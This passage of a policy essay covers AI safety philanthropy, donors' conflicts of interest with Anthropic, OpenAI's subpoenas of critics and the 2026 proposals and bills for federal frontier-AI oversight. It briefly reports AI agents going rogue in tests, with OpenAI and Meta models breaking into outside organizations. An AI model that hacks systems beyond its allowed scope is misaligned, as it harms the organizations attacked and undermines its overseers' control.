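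The stake is probably worth much more now. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, and Fortune put its value at $965 billion in 2026 (*Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*). If Forbes used the earlier valuation and the stake is still the same share of the company, it would now be worth about $2.6 billion.

The transfer means the couple can't get richer from the stake, but they will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. At the time, $500 million was about 2 percent of the $21 billion that Forbes counted in Moskovitz's fortune and the couple's foundation, so the stake gave them little reason to shape their grants around one company.

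Personal ties are harder to give up than shares. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, had joined the company by February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy covers personal investments and grant recommendations, but it can't stop people from trusting their friends' judgment.

Jaan Tallinn invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups, including Anthropic and DeepMind, hoping to steer AI toward safety. He told Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" but that the plan had failed because people who worried in private avoided acting in public. He has kept his money in AI. He concedes that critics have a fair point about investing in a technology he fears, but argues that AI founders could easily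 have raised the money elsewhere and that he can give more when his investments do well.

His grants to the Center for AI Policy, which wanted to license developers such as Anthropic, are better evidence of independence than his arguments.

| Holder | Tie to Anthropic | What they have done about it |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Invested in 2021; about $500 million in late 2025 | Moved the stake to a nonprofit vehicle |
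| Tallinn | Invested in 2021 | Gives to AI safety, including groups that want strict rules |
| Seven co-founders | About 1.8% each | Pledged to give away 80% of their wealth |
| Ford and Cummings foundations | Bought shares directly | Hold them in their ordinary investment pools |

The foundations' purchases of Anthropic shares show that ties to the company extend beyond AI safety donors. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that both foundations rarely invest in single companies. In all, three foundations bought shares, without special agreements.

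The Anthropic co-founders' pledges could far exceed all the other holdings. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledges at about $38 billion, based on Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. At a valuation of $965 billion, the same shares would be worth about $97 billion, more than four times what Moskovitz and Tuna had.

In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But Smith describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and OpenAI's own foundation to be the two main channels for the boom's money.

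*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that Anthropic employees will tend to fund the same things, even though some of them disagree with the company, because they share friends, advisers, information and a financial interest. The essay concedes that employees of drug companies often give to groups that criticize the industry, and calls its prediction testable. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks funding is already biased. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", though Coefficient has other reasons for avoiding pause campaigns.

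Some recipients have tried to avoid conflicts of interest. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have no published policy on gifts from developers' employees. Such gifts will be harder to refuse if they become the field's largest source of money. An employee's conflict of interest is likely to matter less for a transparency law, which costs Anthropic little, than for a pause, which could cost it a great deal.

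### Hidden donors on both sides

Outsiders can look for such conflicts only if they know who the donors are. Transformer argued that Public First Action, which lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, was betraying its own principles by passing unnamed donors' money to super PACs. The group declined to discuss its donors.

Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He is right, but that only shows the practice is common. Transformer acknowledged that secrecy about an AI model could be far more dangerous than secrecy about a donor. Transformer also has no obvious reason to favor the industry in its criticism, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

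Leading the Future also has a nonprofit with unnamed donors, Build American AI. Transformer found that Perplexity, an AI company whose government contracts bar it from election spending, had given $100,000 to Leading the Future through a legally separate entity. Both sides therefore hide some of their funding, but Public First Action hides more of the money that pays for election advertisements.

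Donors sometimes have good reasons for privacy, but someone who pays for advertisements to influence voters has a weaker claim to it than an ordinary member of a persecuted group. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organization, to hand over its membership list, because members had been threatened and had lost jobs when their names became public. When the court freed corporations to spend on elections in 2010, it upheld disclosure rules for campaign advertising. Public First Action could meet the objection to anonymous donations without changing its position on AI, by using only named donors' money for elections.

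### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI and opposed its plan to become a more conventional company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's part in founding Encode, and any communications between Encode, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) says OpenAI also asked Calvin for his private communications about SB 53.

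OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits in the Musk lawsuit, and six of them had no part in the case, according to the Particle News summary *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog group called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. He wrote that he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him.

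OpenAI argued that a company's critics should say who pays them. The Decoder reported that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the San Francisco Standard that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when someone asks about their funding. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with a commercial rival, and that subpoenas are a standard part of any lawsuit.

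Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode, and that OpenAI found it hard to believe that people "just, like, actually care about this". Encode refused to hand over any documents. In October, Calvin said Encode had heard nothing since.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about Musk, who was suing it while running a competitor, but the nearest known link between Musk and Encode is remote. He gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which later supported Encode, by which time most of its money came from another donor. OpenAI's demand for communications about SB 53, a state bill, is much harder to justify as part of a dispute over its corporate structure. Kwon said that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only sent in "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Later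 reporting that OpenAI lobbied against the bill makes the demand look worse.

Some people inside OpenAI were uncomfortable too. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so possibly risked his career. He thought Musk was out to get OpenAI, but that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

The subpoenas harmed even groups with nothing to hide. Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the news coverage, according to a repost titled *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. Donors who read about this would have another reason to give anonymously, so a company's attempt to expose its critics' funding may have made donors less willing to be named.

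### A few rich people and the public agenda

Publishing donors' names would not satisfy critics who think no private donor should have so much influence. The political theorist Rob Reich makes this case most carefully in *Just Giving* (2018). He argues that a foundation has no customers who can leave and no voters who can remove its leaders. Tax law also subsidizes the money, so the public helps pay for one rich person's view of the public good.

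Reich still thinks foundations can justify themselves by trying risky, long-term ideas that companies and elected officials neglect, and then leaving the public to decide whether to adopt them.

Berger's defense is similar. He told Smith that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical case but wouldn't win a majority vote or find a market. Coefficient Giving supports shrimp welfare, for example. Berger also thinks philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate.

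This is a good defense of funding research but a weaker defense of funding lobbying. A funder who pays for safety experiments leaves the decision about regulation to others, while one who pays to get a law passed is trying to settle it. Lobbying is easier to defend in one respect, since the public subsidizes gifts to lobbying groups less because they aren't tax-deductible. And if most voters already want AI regulation, a lobbying group may be helping a majority to be heard, since Olson argued that large groups struggle to organize on their own.

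Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and Moskovitz and Tuna also co-founded Coefficient Giving, which advises them, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's account of a conversation with Tuna. That leaves few people well placed to tell them they are wrong. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged this danger and asked for more funders to correct its blind spots.

Funders can also change what existing movements ask for. In "The Price of Civil Rights" (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis describes how the Garland Fund, a small left-wing foundation, influenced the NAACP in the 1920s. The NAACP's priority had been lynching and mob violence, but the fund's leaders were more interested in education. Because the NAACP needed their money, it turned toward the lawsuits that eventually ended legal school segregation. Francis calls this movement capture. The lawsuits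 did great good, so her case shows that a funder can redirect a movement without ruining it, but the people most at risk of violence did not choose the change.

The closest parallel in AI is Encode, which moved from bail algorithms to bills on catastrophic risk with support from AI safety donors. But its leaders may have changed their minds on their own after ChatGPT came out, as many people did. There is no public evidence that any donor asked Encode to change its focus when making a grant.

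Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after Google forced her out, argues that the focus on extinction risk draws attention away from present harms. In a 2022 essay for Wired, she wrote that effective altruists' money was driving the AI research agenda. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, she and three co-authors objected to its "fearmongering and AI hype". They wanted regulators to deal with the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without consent, and the concentration of power in a few companies.

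Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI catastrophes, present problems such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, and rated their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

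The researchers don't appear to have wanted this result in order to help extinction campaigners. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that Hoes called the catastrophic scenarios "sci-fi doom". Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or".

The experiments measured what people worry about just after reading a few headlines. Gebru's complaint is also about money, researchers and lawmakers' time, which may be scarcer than worry. The evidence on these is indirect:

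- States passed many laws on deepfakes, discrimination and children's safety during the same years in which extinction risk became a political subject.
- In October 2025 ten foundations, led by MacArthur and Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on people's lives. This is about $100 million a year, a quarter of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025.
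- Gebru's institute started with $3.7 million from donors that included the Ford Foundation, so her side depends on foundations too.

Money for present harms has grown but remains well behind money for catastrophic risk. The sharper conflict is over particular laws. Berger and Oehlsen find some rules aimed at smaller harms too restrictive. If Congress accepted a federal law on catastrophic risk in exchange for overriding state laws on chatbots or hiring algorithms, it would replace one set of protections with another.

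### Is the public's fear of AI real?

Kahn reports that in August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning Americans against AI and data centers. Amodei replied that the problem was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", and that companies would regain it by curing diseases rather than through "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin".

The Pew Research Center, which has no stake in AI regulation, has for years asked Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in December 2022, 52 percent in August 2023 and 50 percent in 2025. Nearly all the increase came in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, when the new advocacy groups were barely operating, and the share then stayed flat while their spending grew. Warnings from executives such as Altman and Amodei could have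 contributed in 2023, but so could people's experience of using ChatGPT.

Campaigners on both sides have commissioned polls that favored their position. During the fight over SB 1047, the California Chamber of Commerce asked voters about a law that it said could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and respondents opposed it. Critics accused the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which supported the bill, of slanting its questions. The institute then wrote a new version of the poll with Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, and supporters still clearly outnumbered opponents.

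Independent polls have also found public support for AI rules. In 2025 Pew found that 58 percent of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. A Gallup survey that year found that 80 percent wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to help America compete with China, so the project had no reason to exaggerate support for slowing down. These polls do not show support for a particular bill, but they are evidence that lobbyists did not invent the public's wish for rules.

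The public's reasons differ from the donors', however. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, some of whom are advocates, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They conclude that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilization and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A campaign can use this finding honestly if its bill also addresses those problems. If it advertises on children's safety but lobbies only for reports on catastrophic risk, voters will not get what they thought they were supporting.

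Payments to online creators raise a similar problem of candor. The Future of Life Institute has offered grants to people who make videos about AI risk, and ControlAI sponsored a 2025 episode of the YouTube science show SciShow, which disclosed the sponsorship. Viewers who know about a sponsor can discount the message. Meta was less open when it paid a consulting firm to place opinion pieces and letters hostile to TikTok in local newspapers, a campaign The Washington Post revealed in 2022.

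The Post also reported that American Edge, a group that campaigned against tech regulation and presented itself as a coalition of local voices, started with a single $4 million gift from Facebook. Critics make a similar accusation about Irreplaceable. But a partner such as National Nurses United has its own members and dues, and could keep campaigning if Irreplaceable's donors withdrew.

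## 2026: developers ask for binding rules

Anthropic was the only frontier developer to endorse SB 53 before it became law in 2025. In June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published proposals for federal oversight within about three weeks, and in September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. The three companies disagree about who should check a dangerous model and whether anyone outside the company should be able to stop its release.

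### What each developer wants

Anthropic (2026) published the most demanding proposal, its Advanced AI Framework. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a safety plan, certify each year that they had followed it, and publish a risk report every six months. Each would need an outside evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports, publish a review and be free to disagree with the company.

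Fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic also wants a way to block or deter dangerous releases, and it offers several options. In the main one, an agency could bar a company from releasing new models if the company skipped its reports, used an unqualified evaluator, or went ahead with a model that its own assessment or the evaluator's had found too dangerous. One suggested safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own judgment of the risk, so it could not act against a model it thought dangerous if the company had filed its reports and neither its own assessment nor a qualified evaluator's had found the model too dangerous.

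Dario Amodei set out the case for binding rules in an essay on 10 June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) called his ideas far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

A week earlier, OpenAI had published its own plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which would make the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation the main government institution for frontier safety. The center would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that such a requirement has force only if the center has enough staff to keep up with every release. According to CSO Online's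 *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), OpenAI argued that regulators should not decide whether a model can be deployed. The plan accepts more regulation than OpenAI did in 2024, when it backed three federal bills that contained no safety duty, but less than the licensing Altman proposed in 2023.

Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, went further on 9 September. He wrote that AI's growing role in its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. He said developers should have to monitor their models for behavior that violates human intent and promptly notify any organization whose security a model breaches during testing. He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but did not say who would enforce this. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress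 for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* also lists mandatory alignment tests before deployment among his demands, but his post describes these tests as a check that OpenAI had imposed on its own Astra model.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a new regulator that the industry would pay for and a federal agency would supervise. Google compares it to several existing bodies, including the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the power grid, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Developers would publish a safety plan and attest before each major release that they had followed it. Yearly audits would at first check only whether a company had followed its own plan. The company could respond to the findings before the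 auditor finished the report, which would then go to the regulator in confidence. Google counts these audits among the elements of a meaningful policy, but Walker (2026), its president of global affairs, calls them "independent, voluntary audits" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, so it is unclear whether Google wants them to be compulsory.

The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* cites Politico on a weakness in the comparison with FINRA. FINRA has little to do with approving new investment products, while the AI version would exist mainly to review new models. FINRA also gets its money from more than 3,000 firms, whereas a regulator with five or six members would depend far more on each.

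Meta's position is known mostly from reports of a phone call. Politico reported that Mark Zuckerberg spoke to President Trump in the week of 17 August about a national AI regulator. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the idea. Another source said he had only asked for appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach. In an August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership".

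xAI has been the least forthcoming. David Sacks says that Musk, its owner, supports a voluntary body like the one that rates Hollywood films. The company also sued over Colorado's AI law.

| Obligation | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety plans | Yes, plus risk reports twice a year | Yes | Yes | — | — |
| Test before release | Yes | Yes, by a federal center | By the developer, which attests to a regulator | Against delaying releases | Prefers voluntary ratings, according to Sacks |
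| Outside audit | Yes, with a public review | Yes | Yearly and confidential, perhaps voluntary | — | — |
| Power to block a model | Yes, with several options | No | Unclear | Opposed a regulator, according to an official | — |
| Liability | Nothing new, but keeps claims under state law | — | — | — | — |
| Federal preemption | Only under a strong federal law, and narrowly | Wants Congress to adopt the common state rules | Wants the federal government to lead on national security | Pressed for it in 2025 | Sued over a state law |

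A dash means that the company took no position in these proposals and statements.

### Auditors in California, audits in Illinois

OpenAI also endorsed four California bills on 9 September, two of which concern auditing. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and accountability. As Lehane describes them, neither bill would require developers to hire an outside assessor. California had dropped that requirement from SB 53 a year earlier, and OpenAI still prefers that Congress, not the states, require outside assessments.

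OpenAI therefore gave up little by endorsing the four bills, which the legislature had already passed. The Next Web reported that Newsom had signed two of them the day before. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills in the past, and said it had reconsidered after the recent jump in AI capabilities. The bills are still useful groundwork, because a state cannot sensibly require audits until there are competent auditors. Anthropic concedes in its framework that a mature industry of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

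In the spring of 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which became the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. Brookings described mandatory outside audits as rapidly becoming the state-level standard, but that seems premature because Massachusetts was still considering them and California had twice failed to adopt them.

OpenAI supported SB 315 and the proposed audits in Massachusetts. In 2024 it had opposed SB 1047, which also included yearly audits but would have banned risky releases as well. Google says it has supported state laws on safety plans, transparency and incident reports, but it does not mention Illinois or state audits.

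OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism". *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, by Lehane, describes this as states settling on a common framework that becomes the basis of a national standard. In 2025 the company wanted Congress to stop the states from regulating AI at all. It may have changed its mind, or realized that the states would not stop regulating.

### Preemption after the moratorium

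After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI rules in July 2025, the Trump administration sought the same result without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to create a task force to fight state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome. The order did not cancel any state law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

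Pressure sometimes worked without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law in May with a weaker one based on notices, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53, and a House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader, and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia still won his June primary against a sitting state senator, 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent.

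Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite a veto request from the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The association's economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

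Congress took the matter up again on 4 June, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have overridden for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption. Trahan said the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, had motivated her.

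Opponents focused on Trahan. Roll Call (2026) reported that Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation and co-founded Public First, called preemption a "generational mistake", and that his group ran advertisements in her state urging her to oppose it. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

The frontier part of the draft became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and add duties as a developer grows:

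- every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents;
- a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit;
- a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge continuously whether its safeguards were good enough.

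Breaking these rules would cost up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

Verifiers would accept a model's safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This test is weaker than it sounds, because a company that is optimistic about AI could use it to justify a good deal of risk. To use invented numbers, if a developer expected $300 billion in benefits from a model and put the chance of a $20 trillion disaster at 1 percent, the expected loss would be $200 billion and the model would pass.

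The bill would also let the commerce secretary restrict or block a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for 90 days at a time. Six weeks earlier, Axios had described Amodei's proposals as far from anything Washington was considering. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill but wanted the government to be able to push companies to fix problems before a catastrophe was imminent.

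In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reporting. The clause targeted the laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would override only weaker state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits wherever they were stricter than the federal ones. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month, and courts would have to decide which law was stronger. For example, a state might require incident reports within 72 hours but impose small fines, while the federal law allowed more time but imposed large ones.

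Trahan's advertisers may have influenced her, but so may the state legislators, and the election had just given Democrats majorities in both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She would then need support from other Republicans, because Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 usually needed, and Trump could veto the bill.

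Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, also wants a federal minimum that states may exceed. He and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems offered to outside customers and only incidents outside structured tests. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have applied to it.

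Meanwhile, the administration kept choosing voluntary arrangements. The Next Web reported that a mandatory 90-day review of new models became a voluntary 30-day window after companies objected that the review would hurt American competitiveness. The White House accord of 29 September was also voluntary. Greg Brockman signed it for OpenAI 20 days after Lehane had written that voluntary commitments were not enough. A company can consistently sign a voluntary commitment while asking for a law, but the accord gave the administration an alternative to point to.

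### Why the developers changed

Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) connected the September announcement to OpenAI's agents going rogue that summer. The incidents probably explain part of it, since the duty to notify an organization that a model has hacked closely fits the Hugging Face attack. But the three companies' main proposals date from June, before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Meta's own incident did not have the same effect. According to the Office of Sen. Blunt Rochester (2026), Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an outside organization during a test. Zuckerberg's call to Trump came about two weeks later.

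Public opinion does not explain the timing well. Concern about AI barely changed in Pew's polls between 2023 and 2025, while the developers first asked for regulation and then backed away from it. Voters' fears may have mattered more to legislators, who could now demand more in return for preemption.

The wish for a single federal rule explains more of the developers' support for binding rules. The moratorium vote showed that Congress would not override state laws without something in return, and Obernolte needed a Democrat's support. The largest developers already had to meet similar requirements in California, and soon would in New York, so repeating them in federal law would add little cost. Philip Morris made a similar calculation about FDA regulation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley,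 as saying that both the big developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and third-party audits.

This fits Google and OpenAI better than Anthropic, which says Congress should leave state law alone unless the federal regime matches the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Although this condition makes Anthropic's proposal the standard, Anthropic would not let companies use compliance with federal rules as a defense against state lawsuits. A company mainly seeking relief from the states would want that protection.

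Competition could matter for all three, since a federal law would also bind Meta and xAI, which have promised less. Lehane wrote that the rules should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and should not entrench them. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds would protect most start-ups, but a newcomer that reached the top tier would have to find a licensed verifier when there might be very few. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a conservative commentary by Amuse on X, warns about this bottleneck.

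### Which rules the developers pay for

Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on, but not which side it took. The commentary on Amuse on X cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act in September. The bill then combined audits with preemption, so OpenAI could have been paying for either. Trahan's rewrite makes the two motives easier to tell apart, because a developer that wanted preemption now has much less reason to support the bill than one that wanted audits.

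The trade association's chief executive, Matt Schruers, has already softened his position on preemption slightly. At a debate on 1 December he said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the question was whether companies would have a harmonized national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal minimum would not create a harmonized approach, because states could still add to it.

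Election spending only roughly matched what the companies said. The Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which wants preemption, but withdrew a second gift in the month OpenAI called for mandatory rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, whose position on preemption is close to Anthropic's.

Anthropic now pays outsiders to campaign for rules that would bind it, and OpenAI appears to lobby for some such rules. Both support rules on safety plans, incident reports and outside assessments. Anthropic has also proposed a power to block models, which OpenAI, with far more users, opposes. There is no public account of how much of Anthropic's $40 million, if any, has gone toward that proposal.

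No developer is known to pay for advocacy of a regulator that could refuse a model on its own judgment. The closest proposal is from Representative Josh Gottheimer, whom Public First Action praised in its advertisements. He wants mandatory government review and has said that private audits alone are not enough. But Anthropic's framework suggests ways to prevent an agency from using such discretion. No developer is known to pay for advocacy of a ban or an enforced pause either, although Lehane now writes about deciding when development should stop.

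The same is true of liability. Anthropic would preserve the claims that people can already bring under state law, though a federal law could easily have taken them away. But none of the companies has proposed making developers pay for a catastrophe even when they followed the rules, as the Center for AI Policy's model law would have done. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, made the clearest recent request for liability rules in a plan for the new Congress that also called for mandatory incident reports and a government power to halt dangerous models.
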